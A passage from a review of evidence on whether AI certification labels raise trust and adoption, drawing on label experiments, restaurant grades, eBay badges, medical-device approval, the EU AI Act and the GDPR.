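|---|---|---|---|
| 128, through social media | Separate groups | Simple | 18% of the scale |
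| 232, through social media | Separate groups | Simple | 37% |
| 232, through social media | Separate groups | Detailed | 41% |
| 846, matched to the UK population | Separate groups | Detailed | 11% |
| 302, matched to the Swiss population, high stakes | Same people, before and after | Digital Trust Label | 8% |
| 302, matched to the Swiss population, low stakes | Same people, before and after | Digital Trust Label | 5% |

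The samples chosen to resemble a national population gave the smallest gains.

Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels matter more when the stakes are high, but willingness to use low-stakes systems was already high, which left less room for improvement. The label closed almost the same share of the remaining distance to 100 in both cases (about 18% for high stakes and 16% for low stakes). De Almeida and colleagues found no reliable difference between high and low stakes in their UK sample. In the Swiss survey, the system's purpose mattered more than whether it had a label, as people were less willing to use a certified system for a high-stakes decision (61.3) than an uncertified one for a low-stakes decision (71.5).

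De Almeida and colleagues claim in their subtitle that labels "increase adoption through trust", but they measured only intention. Their evidence for trust as the mechanism is that the label had no significant effect on intention once they accounted for participants' trust ratings. However, they randomised only the label, and asked about trust and intention in the same questionnaire. In the second study, the two sets of ratings were very strongly related, with standardised coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90 for the two kinds of trust they measured. Both sets may reflect a general liking for the system.

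### What people read into a label

People in these experiments learned more about the label than most buyers would. In the UK study, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. A buyer might see only a small mark on a website, or miss it. De Almeida and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check how participants understood the label. Their result is therefore closer to the effect of a label that people have noticed and had explained to them.

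*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found in a preregistered online experiment that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution, so a respected certifier might increase trust where an unknown one would not. But people who readily trust institutions may also be easier to reassure about AI, in which case changing the certifier would make less difference. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but they understood these seals least.

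Scharowski and colleagues found similar misunderstandings when they interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. Its 35 criteria fall into four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Eleven interviewees indicated that the security criteria covered what they had expected, but only two indicated this for the fair user interaction criteria. Several noticed that the label gave no information about how often the AI system was right, and some worried that this could lead to "blind trust".

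Their worry seems justified, since even the label's reliability category is partly about keeping the service running, which has little to do with whether a diagnosis is correct. Yet the median willingness to use AI rose with the label in all six of the survey's scenarios, including medical diagnosis. Only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 81% would rather use an AI system with the label than one without it. A certificate for careful data handling can apparently make people more willing to accept an AI system's medical judgement.

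Certifiers might win more trust by printing more on a label without examining the system any more closely. In de Almeida and colleagues' second study, the detailed label scored about half a point higher than the simple one on trust in the system's competence. The detailed label named the principles that MyJob was supposed to meet but gave no results from testing it.

People also respond to graded labels. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 adults in Germany and Austria. Some products had no label, and the others had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the grade, as did the price participants said they would pay. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust or acceptance, so participants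 were not simply responding to any favourable message.

The grade didn't change what participants thought of the brand. But each brand appeared with only one product, so participants had little chance to form an opinion of it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a good grade for one product won't help a company sell its others.

Pfeuffer assigned the grades at random and didn't tell participants what a product had to do to earn green instead of yellow. The responses therefore show that people follow a grade, presumably even a worthless one. In an exploratory analysis of this small sample, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the grades, trusting green products more and red ones less. The grades had less effect on people who rated their knowledge lower, although supporters often recommend labels for people who can't judge AI themselves.

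### What happens to systems without a label

A certificate also affects its holder's competitors. In the UK study, each participant rated two AI systems, the second of which never had a label. The first system had a label for one group but not for the other. Average intention to use the second system was 3.03 in the group that had seen the label and 3.32 in the group that had not. Trust in the second system's competence was also lower in the group that had seen the label, but the groups did not differ reliably in how well-meaning and honest they thought the system was.

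This loss matters because total adoption depends on all the systems on offer. If people judged each system separately, and the two effects stayed the same as more systems obtained labels, average intention to use AI systems would fall whenever fewer than about 31% of them had a label. At 20%, for example, a gain of 0.64 on a fifth of systems would not make up for a loss of 0.29 on the rest. In practice, buyers compare systems and can switch to a labelled one, so use need not fall. The calculation shows only that a label can help its holder while lowering average intention to use AI systems.

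The 0.29 may also understate the loss. Every participant, including those who saw no label, read that some AI systems had received one and that the unlabelled system they were shown "has not received a certification label". De Almeida and colleagues did this so that both groups would know labels existed. But the notice may have lowered ratings, and the experiment had no comparison group that had never heard of certification. If the notice lowered an unlabelled system's rating by 0.2 points, a labelled system would gain only 0.44 points compared with a world without labels.

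Still, unlabelled systems lost much less than in the economic models where buyers refuse anything uncertified. Pfeuffer's participants were even more lenient, rating unlabelled products roughly the same as products with the intermediate, yellow grade. Pfeuffer had found the same pattern in an earlier study of 102 people, with a label that covered only data security and privacy.

Voluntary labelling leads to unravelling only if buyers assume the worst about sellers who don't display a label. If buyers instead assume unlabelled products are average, a seller that expects a red grade does better without a label, and one that expects yellow gains nothing by applying. Only green labels would then appear, and buyers would keep overrating products that would have earned a red one.

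Compulsory grades would expose those products but might reduce the use of AI where many systems are poor. Pfeuffer's participants had no reason to think a seller was hiding a bad grade, but buyers who knew that any seller could apply for certification might become more suspicious over time.

### Handing real decisions to AI

Erlei and colleagues come closest to measuring adoption because their participants had to choose whether to use AI, and the choice affected their pay. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of a skin spot showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They earned money for every correct answer and could either answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems.

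A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time without help. They replaced the ten systems after every decision, keeping the share of bad ones the same, so that nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

The groups were also told different amounts about the systems. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy in an earlier test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system trained on poor data can do well in a test and fail on new cases. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the training data, so they could tell for certain which systems were good.

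The experiment tests disclosure rather than certification. The researchers supplied the accuracy scores themselves, so participants had no certifier to trust or doubt. No seller had to decide whether to pay for an assessment. Partial disclosure resembles a certificate with a known rate of false passes, because it flagged every good system and one in three bad ones. Unlike the participants, though, buyers of certified products seldom know that rate.

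The experiment's design determines the first two columns of figures in the table. The last column gives the share of decisions that participants delegated, with the no-disclosure and partial-disclosure groups combined.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a correct answer from a system picked at random | Chance if picked from those with high scores | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
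| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

When six of the ten systems were bad, delegating at random was worse than guessing unaided, which was about 55% accurate. The accuracy scores made delegation the better choice, as a useful certificate is supposed to. People should therefore have delegated more, but partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often they delegated, whether three, six or nine systems were bad.

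Partial disclosure did help participants choose better systems. They gave about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The information mostly shifted use from bad systems to good ones. However, each group had only 50 people, and the estimate was least precise where bad systems were rare, so the results can't rule out a moderate increase in delegation there.

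Full disclosure had a larger effect. Erlei and colleagues tested it only in the market with nine bad systems. Participants there delegated 57.7% of decisions, compared with about a third in the other groups facing the same market. This is the best experimental evidence that removing doubt about quality increases use of AI. But people still made 42% of the decisions themselves, even though they could see which system would be right nine times out of ten. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30, on average.

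Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but they didn't test these explanations. If similar reasons hold outside the laboratory, even a perfect certificate would leave much useful AI unused. But the 57.7% comes from only 30 people in an extreme market, where someone who sees nine bad systems may reasonably hesitate to use the tenth.

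Experience did little to make up for a lack of information. Participants found out after every decision whether the answer had been right, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. They guessed too high when bad systems were rare and too low when bad systems were common. Outside the laboratory, users of AI often don't get such prompt feedback, so they would probably learn even less.

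### Managers, prices and time

A job applicant can't choose whether MyJob reads her application, because the employer has already decided. Her stated intention to use such systems indicates at most whether she would apply. A manager makes the adoption decision, but these experiments recruited members of the public who answered for themselves. A manager also has to consider price, existing software, legal exposure and staff objections, and may have experts who can test the system directly.

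Applicants' opinions could still influence managers. A label that reassures applicants might ease the fear of public backlash that the CDEI described. The label might also make managers more cautious by reminding them of the risks. An experiment on job applicants can't show which effect would be stronger.

The experiments also didn't make participants pay for certification. Pfeuffer only asked how much more people would pay for a better grade. In the studies by de Almeida and colleagues and by Scharowski and colleagues, the labelled system cost participants no more than the unlabelled one. A survey that mentions no price can't measure how many buyers would leave if sellers passed on the cost of certification.

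People who buy a certified system may not keep using it. In the label experiments, participants judged a short description within minutes and never saw the system make a mistake. After a serious error, users might lose more trust in a certified system than in an uncertified one because they had expected more of it, or they might excuse the error because experts had approved the system. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks or months as they used a certified system.

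De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that the label's novelty may also have helped it. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees said that organic food now has 20 labels, which consumers can hardly tell apart. Participants in the Swiss and UK studies saw only one AI label.

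## Sales after certification in other markets

Experiments can show that a label changes what people say about an AI system. To learn whether labels also change what people buy, researchers have used sales records from other markets, mainly restaurants and online marketplaces. Some labels in these markets don't come from independent certifiers. Government inspectors grade restaurants, and eBay, which earns a commission on sales, awards its own badges.

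The best studies compare the same sellers' sales with and without the certification mark, because well-run sellers are more likely to be certified and would sell more anyway.

### What a mark is worth to its holder

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but diners knew little about the results. Each restaurant received a grade card at its next inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

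Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used sales-tax records to follow the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first hygiene grade card provided a comparison. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The gain from an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant.

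eBay's British site allowed an even closer comparison. In 2009 eBay introduced a "Top Rated Seller" badge for sellers with good service records. It reviews their status once a month, and many sellers list the same item again and again, so the same seller often offered an identical item at the same price with and without the badge. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared such listings from nearly 23,000 sellers. The badge raised the chance of a sale from 27% to about 29%, a gain of roughly 8%. Some of that came from a better position in search results. Among listings that eBay showed to shoppers equally often, the gain was 7%. Buyers would pay about 89p more for a typical £14 item if the seller had a badge.

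An American website where people hire electricians, decorators and other professionals for work on their homes gave professionals a badge once it had checked their proof of an occupational licence, typically six days after they uploaded it. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) compared bids that the same professionals made shortly before and after the badge appeared, and found no detectable change in how often customers hired them. A professional's first review, by contrast, raised the chance of being hired by 2.8 percentage points.

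Farronato and colleagues conclude that customers care far more about reviews and prices than about licences. The evidence supports that ranking, but it doesn't show that the licence badge had no effect. Only 7% of bids led to a recorded hire, so a gain proportional to the one on eBay would add half a percentage point. Most of their estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Customers may also have learned about licences in other ways, since some professionals mentioned theirs in their profiles, or they may have assumed that everyone on the site had one.

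The closest parallel to a certificate for an AI company's management system is ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards. It had spread to more than 560,000 sites worldwide by the mid-2000s. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* followed every publicly traded American manufacturer that obtained a certificate between 1987 and 1997. Three years after certification, these firms were doing better financially than every group of comparable firms in the study, though the size of the gap varied by group.

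This is weaker evidence than the restaurant and eBay results. Firms chose when to apply, and a firm that expects to do well may be more willing to pay for a certificate. Financial results can also improve without more customers. Gavin Dick, of Kent Business School, reviewed research on ISO 9001, the standard in the family that firms are certified to, and concluded that lower waste is the benefit that can safely be credited to certification. Lower waste raises profits even if sales stay the same.

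### New customers or rivals' customers

A 5.7% rise for A-grade restaurants could come from diners switching restaurants rather than eating out more. Suppose half the restaurants in a city have an A, the other half are still waiting for a card, and each A restaurant takes 2.8% of a waiting restaurant's revenue. Comparing the two groups would show a gap of nearly 6%, even though diners' total spending hadn't changed.

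Jin and Leslie offer some evidence that total sales grew. On average, the cards raised restaurant revenue, while restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area fell relative to prices elsewhere and to other prices in the area. If revenue rises while prices fall, restaurants must be serving more. Restaurant employment also rose relative to other counties and to other kinds of retailing in Los Angeles, and that comparison isn't distorted by restaurants taking customers from each other.

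This is the best sign in any of these studies that a quality mark can enlarge a market. But the paper covers it in only a few lines and a footnote, with no figures for the size of the increase, and the price index also covered two neighbouring counties. The television report may also have put people off restaurants in late 1997, in which case part of the later growth was a recovery. The grades could still have helped by reassuring those diners, but restoring confidence after a sudden loss is different from winning over people who had never eaten out.

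On eBay, badged sellers seem to have taken their extra sales largely from other sellers. Elfenbein and colleagues found that when the share of badged listings in a category rose by ten percentage points, the chance of a sale fell by 0.4 percentage points for sellers without a badge and by nearly twice as much for sellers who already had one, which suggests that badged sellers competed mainly with each other.

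By a rough calculation, if a category has 100 listings, 20 of them with a badge, and ten more gain one, total sales fall slightly from about 27. The ten newly badged listings make about 0.2 more sales between them, at 2.2 percentage points each, while the other 90, with or without a badge, together lose about 0.4. The estimates come from different sets of listings, so the calculation can't establish that the badge reduced trade, but it gives no sign of growth. Sellers who gained a badge would still have seen a clear benefit in their own figures, and eBay's badged sellers earned an estimated £26.8 million extra in the first year.

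Stricter licensing also did not increase demand on the home-services website, according to the 2024 published version of a study by Farronato and colleagues that compared states and occupations with different rules. This result measures the effect of licensing laws rather than the badge, and it includes the effect of the higher prices that came with stricter rules.

### When the requirements change

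eBay has changed its badge requirements several times, which makes it possible to see how a certificate's strictness and content affect a market.

In September 2009, eBay's American site replaced its seller badge with the Top Rated Seller badge, which was harder to earn. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, found that the average share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Some product categories lost far more badges than others, so the researchers could compare heavily affected categories with those that were hardly affected.

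In the three months after the badge standard became stricter, prices rose by about 2.7% for sellers who had no badge before or after the change, and by about twice as much for those who kept theirs. Prices fell slightly only for sellers who lost a badge. Sellers who had never had one benefited because a missing badge had been a sign of poor service under the easier standard, and buyers thought better of the unbadged group once it included many decent sellers.

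The same could happen with AI. In the economic models, an uncertified system may become impossible to sell because buyers assume it is bad. That assumption is less reasonable when the certificate is demanding, so buyers may keep using uncertified systems. An easy certificate that nearly every supplier holds hurts the few without it more, including newcomers that have not had time to apply.

The eBay categories that lost more badges also attracted more sellers new to the category, some of them very good and some very bad. An extra 10% fall in the share of badged sellers led to 1.2% more entrants over three months, though the difference faded after six months. Of the entrants, 87% already sold in another eBay category.

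Hui, Saeedi and colleagues estimate that buyers also gained, with their average benefit rising by about 2%, based on the difference between what winning bidders in eBay auctions were willing to pay and what they paid. This benefit is measured per purchase, so it could rise even if the number of purchases did not. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the gains arose mostly in markets with more complaints. In it, Hui says that a ride-hailing platform might do better to lower the bar, because passengers don't need a superstar driver and the platform mainly wants to avoid terrible ones.

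In February 2016 eBay changed the criteria for the badge. The old criteria counted poor reviews and every buyer complaint, which eBay thought unfair because sellers could lose the badge when a courier was late. The new ones counted only cancelled orders, complaints that eBay had to settle against the seller, and late deliveries according to tracking data.

Sellers responded by working on the measures that now counted toward certification. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that they had improved on these measures within six months. Sellers just short of the new threshold improved much more than those just above it, who had less to gain.

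*When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, an article by Sifat and Alam (2026) for the American Marketing Association, reports that buyers received no explicit notice of the new rules but seem to have worked out how useful the badge was. In categories where eBay's new measures closely matched customer satisfaction, buyers were more likely to choose badged listings and to return to eBay within six months. The badge had less influence where the match was poor, though it was just as visible. The return visits are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring continued use.

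The redesign also shifted sales towards large sellers, especially in categories with critical customers. Total sales on eBay did not necessarily grow, so large sellers may have gained at the expense of small ones. eBay judged sellers on their whole record, which requires a certain volume of sales, and a large seller has more to gain from a badge that covers everything it sells. In an interview with Sifat and Alam, the researchers suggested certifying individual listings, so that a small seller could earn trust for one product without a long sales history. For AI, the equivalent would be to certify a particular system rather than the company behind it.

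### When a certificate moves demand

The differences between these cases suggest when customers act on a certificate. None of the studies covers buyers of AI, so any conclusion about AI is an inference.

Buyers have to see the mark while they are choosing for it to affect sales. Restaurant cards were in the window, and eBay's badge appeared in the search results. But eBay's detailed seller ratings were one click away on a profile page, which fewer than 1% of buyers opened. When Farronato and colleagues surveyed people who had recently paid for work on their homes, 61% were sure their professional had a licence, but most of those had found out only when they signed the contract.

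An AI certificate can meet this condition in formal purchasing, where a hospital or bank can ask for it before drawing up a shortlist. It would reach fewer people who open a chatbot on their phones. Many others use AI within software such as a payroll program or a search engine, and may not know which company's model it relies on.

Being visible is not enough, however. Customers appear to have paid little attention to the licence badge, though it was prominent too. Fewer than 1% of those surveyed named licensing among their three main reasons for choosing a professional.

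A mark also has to be easy to interpret, as a letter grade in a restaurant window is, and it has to distinguish one seller from another. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the grading scheme began to 83% by 2003. As the share rises, customers learn less from an A, although the few restaurants without one stand out more. On eBay, the badge's effect was about 50% larger in categories where 14% of listings carried one than in categories where 31% did. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that badges are rare where service is poor, which is where buyers most need help. If every large AI developer holds the same certificate, it will do little to move customers between them.

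AI systems are also harder to sum up in a letter grade than kitchens are, because a system may be excellent at summarising contracts and poor at spotting fraud. Los Angeles inspectors visited each restaurant about twice a year, and a kitchen probably doesn't change much between visits. A supplier can alter an AI system overnight with an update, so the buyer would need to know which version the certificate covers.

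Certificates matter most where buyers have little other information about quality. On eBay, sellers with relatively few past ratings gained about 45% more from the badge than well-established ones. The badge's effect was also almost twice as large in markets with many competing sellers as in those where a few dominated. Elfenbein and colleagues cite Xiao (2010), which found that certification had little effect on demand for childcare if providers already supplied other information about quality. They also cite evidence that eBay's badge lost some of its value in the United States once the site offered buyers more protection against bad purchases.

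By this standard, many AI buyers already have enough information about quality. They can try a chatbot for free, look up its benchmark scores and ask colleagues what they use. Well-known developers also have reputations to protect. A certificate confirming that a popular system writes fluently or answers quickly would probably have as little effect as the licence badge. Unknown suppliers with good products have more to gain from certification, which may help them win business from well-known rivals if they can afford it.

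Trials and benchmarks are much less informative about rare failures. If an AI system makes a serious error once in every 1,000 uses, a buyer who tests it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no such error. If the buyer then uses the system a million times a year, it should expect about 1,000 serious errors annually. Customer reviews pool far more experience than one buyer's trial, but they include only the failures that customers notice. Farronato and colleagues similarly warn that the star ratings in their own data are unlikely to reflect hidden dangers, long-term safety or harm to other people.

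The strongest argument for an AI certificate is that it can cover failures buyers can't observe. But eBay buyers trusted the badge most where it agreed with their own experience, and experience can't confirm a claim about failures they never see. Many occupational licences are meant to protect customers from hidden dangers such as faulty wiring behind a wall, yet the licence badge is the one badge that produced no measurable response.

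Diners responded to restaurant hygiene grades even though they can rarely trace an illness to a particular kitchen. They had also recently seen the conditions in some of those kitchens on television. Buyers of AI might similarly pay attention to a safety certificate after a widely reported failure, but very little before one.

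## Costs, delays and market entry

Sales records can't show which products certification delayed or kept off the market. Researchers have estimated these losses by studying the effects of government rule changes or by comparing places with different rules.

Nearly all the strong evidence concerns compulsory schemes, which can keep a product off the market until it passes. Suppliers can keep selling while they wait for a voluntary certificate. The evidence therefore probably overstates how much voluntary certification would reduce the use of AI systems, unless large customers refuse to buy without a certificate.

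### Where the time and money go

Fixed fees are hardest on small suppliers, but the fee may not be the main expense. The supplier also has to write documentation, hire people who know the rules and pay its staff while it waits for certification. Even if the certificate is free, a start-up that spends €100,000 a month needs another €600,000 to survive a six-month wait.

The wait for certification depends partly on how many certifiers there are. If together they can assess 100 systems a year and suppliers submit 150, the wait grows by six months every year.

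Standards can also favour established methods. The main US approval route for moderate-risk medical devices requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A device that works in a new way may have no such predecessor and must then take a slower route. An AI standard that prescribed one way of testing for bias would similarly favour firms that already test that way.

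Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for most products. If an assessment takes three months and a supplier releases a new version every four, customers who accept only certified versions are one version behind for three months out of every four. If the assessment takes a year, they are always three versions behind and may be missing security fixes as well as new features.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that AI governance has a high upfront cost and can slow deployment. They argue that a single assessment before release is not enough, because AI systems and the ways people use them keep changing. Repeated assessment would make a certificate more informative but multiply the costs.

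### What lighter approval did for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of low-risk Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Class II devices usually go through the equivalence route, and high-risk Class III devices need clinical evidence. This is government approval rather than third-party certification, but it imposes the same kinds of cost.

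*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, whose self-reported costs averaged $24 million for the Class II route and $75 million for Class III. Class II approval also delayed sales by ten months on average.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first firm to enter a new device market spent 34% longer in approval than later entrants. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for the first entrant and 21 for a later one. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to enter first, which would make sense if they find delay harder to finance.

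The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, but approval became much faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite pattern, in which pioneers had an advantage. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern thinks the patterns differ because drugs are a fairly homogeneous category with decades of regulation behind them, while devices vary widely. AI systems probably vary even more. If certifiers worked out their requirements on the first applicant of each kind, that applicant would wait longer, and its competitors would benefit from the clearer requirements without the same delay.

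Rogers compared device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements with similar types whose class had not changed. On its own initiative, the agency had moved 12 established device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, and 56 types from Class II to Class I.

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. The number of firms entering the medical-device market for the first time rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. Smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience increased their innovation most.

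The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, and the increase in patents was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. But new entry rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures that used these devices fell by 32%. Lower prices and more choice should increase use, although these figures don't measure how many patients were treated.

Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the first kind of move, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes part of the fall to lawsuits, because firms that no longer needed approval also lost a legal defence. The FDA had also picked device types with relatively good safety records. The study therefore provides good evidence for lighter rules on mature, well-understood products, but much less evidence about new or risky ones.

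### When testing increases use

Testing can also persuade people to use a product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. In the European Union, private certifiers checked only whether a stent performed safely. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town tracked monthly prices and use at many hospitals in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013.

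| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models available to doctors | 39 | 11 |
| Share of models with a published clinical trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% |
| Average number of patients, where a trial was published | 280 for those sold only in the EU | 1,313 |

European doctors also got the stent models sold in both Europe and the United States ten months earlier. Most European models (81%) never reached the United States, but American patients lost less than that because those models made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. Recruiting the extra patients added about nine months to a trial, or roughly $14 million per stent model at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month.

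The benefit of the extra testing was visible in Europe. While a stent already sold there was going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and, on average, increased. Stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. The stents in trials were better on average from the start, but doctors were initially about as uncertain about one group as the other, which makes it more likely that the trials caused the change.

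Some of that increase may have come from rival stents. Grennan and Town also used a statistical model to estimate that the whole market would shrink significantly if Europe required no testing. This supports the claim that independent assessment can raise total adoption in a market where a bad product can kill the patient. Using the same model, they also found that European hospitals learned practically nothing about stent quality from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes, and many AI users are in a similar position.

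In the model, the total benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials lasted at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. The best length depends on existing treatments, because patients lose less by waiting when those treatments are good. Likewise, a hospital with skilled radiologists loses less by waiting for an AI system than a hospital with none.

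Grennan and Town's results fit Rogers's better than they first seem to. Rogers argues that early testing matters most while people are still discovering how a product fails, and that lighter rules become safe once those failures are familiar. The failures of an AI tool that reads invoices may already be familiar, but those of the most capable general-purpose models almost certainly aren't.

Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Heart specialists read trial results closely, whereas many buyers of AI would see only the certificate. A stent also stays the same during a two-year trial, while a developer may replace an AI model several times over that period. Grennan and Town's estimates for monitoring after approval may therefore be more useful for AI. In the ideal case, where doctors learned as much from such monitoring as from a trial and it cost nothing extra, the total benefit would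 rise by 15% to 18%. Software can record its own use more cheaply than a hospital can follow up patients, but a log of what a system did may not show whether anyone was harmed.

### Too few certifiers

Europe has since tightened its rules through the EU Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, which requires stronger clinical evidence and puts many existing products into higher-risk classes. The regulation also left Europe with fewer notified bodies, the private certifiers that governments authorise to assess devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that this shortage delayed products and made certification more expensive.

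Azamatov and colleagues report a median of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate. The figures come from the industry, which has an interest in showing that the rules are slow. But the European Commission's own evaluation found assessment overly complex and costly, with unintended harm to patient care.

Some manufacturers have withdrawn older products because renewing the certificate would cost more than the product earns. Surveys of manufacturers also show that first launches are shifting away from Europe. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* found in a review of medical software that start-ups often lack the regulatory knowledge they need, and that acquiring it costs money.

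These rules already cover some AI. Software that makes a diagnostic claim, such as a system that looks for tumours in scans, generally needs a notified body. A wellness app that makes no such claim usually doesn't. The market for digital health products and wearables, most of which face light requirements or none, is growing by about 15% to 20% a year, compared with 4% to 8% for implants. Azamatov and colleagues warn against blaming regulation for the gap, because implants are also an older and larger market. Still, a firm can avoid an 18-month wait by describing its product more modestly, even if customers use it in much the same way.

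A new EU regulation will limit how long each stage of assessment can take from February 2027. Notified bodies will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the firm's quality management, 90 days to assess the technical documents and 20 days to decide and issue the certificate. If the stages follow one another, assessment could take up to 260 days, not counting a limited number of permitted interruptions.

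The time limits don't increase the number of assessors. If notified bodies can't keep up, they might accept fewer applications or examine each one less thoroughly. From 2028 they will have to publish their median times and costs every year. These figures should show how well the limits work without relying on manufacturers' own reports, though they won't show whether examinations have become less thorough.

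### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Before selling a system for such a use, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the supplier carries out this assessment itself, without third-party certification. A buyer of a hiring system will therefore usually have only the supplier's word that it complies. But some biometric systems need outside assessment by a notified body if their suppliers don't follow the EU's harmonised standards. AI inside products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices, also goes to a notified body.

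The EU AI Act requires a supplier to repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This avoids a new assessment for every small revision, but the supplier usually has to judge which changes are substantial.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI in medical devices the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. Nobody can yet observe how compulsory assessment affects the supply of high-risk AI in Europe, although some firms may already be changing their plans.

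The AI Act's requirements for medical devices will take effect while notified bodies are still renewing older devices' certificates under the Medical Device Regulation. Makers of older high-risk devices must renew by the end of 2027, and makers of most other older devices by the end of 2028. The Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but this failed, so AI devices will have to satisfy both laws.

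*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission puts the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This figure is not a certifier's fee.

Even the upper figure is a tiny fraction of the $24 million that firms reported for a moderate-risk device in the United States. Much of the difference is probably due to the evidence each regime requires, since preparing documents costs far less than running a clinical trial. If an AI certificate required evidence that a system benefits people in practice, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues want for their upper tiers, its cost could rise much closer to the medical figures.

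### What a privacy law did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows how digital markets respond to a broad new compliance burden. It allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. The researchers visited the sites throughout 2018 from what appeared to be a French address. Within a week of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation taking effect, the number of links between websites and suppliers fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative share.

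The number of links had recovered by the end of the year. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happened because websites gradually came to doubt that regulators would enforce the law. Regulators did not penalise websites over their suppliers in 2018. In a later version of the study, overall concentration had also returned to normal by the end of the year, but the effects persisted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. A certification rule that authorities enforced might therefore have a longer-lasting effect.

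The losses among mobile apps were larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and reduced the number of new apps by 47%.

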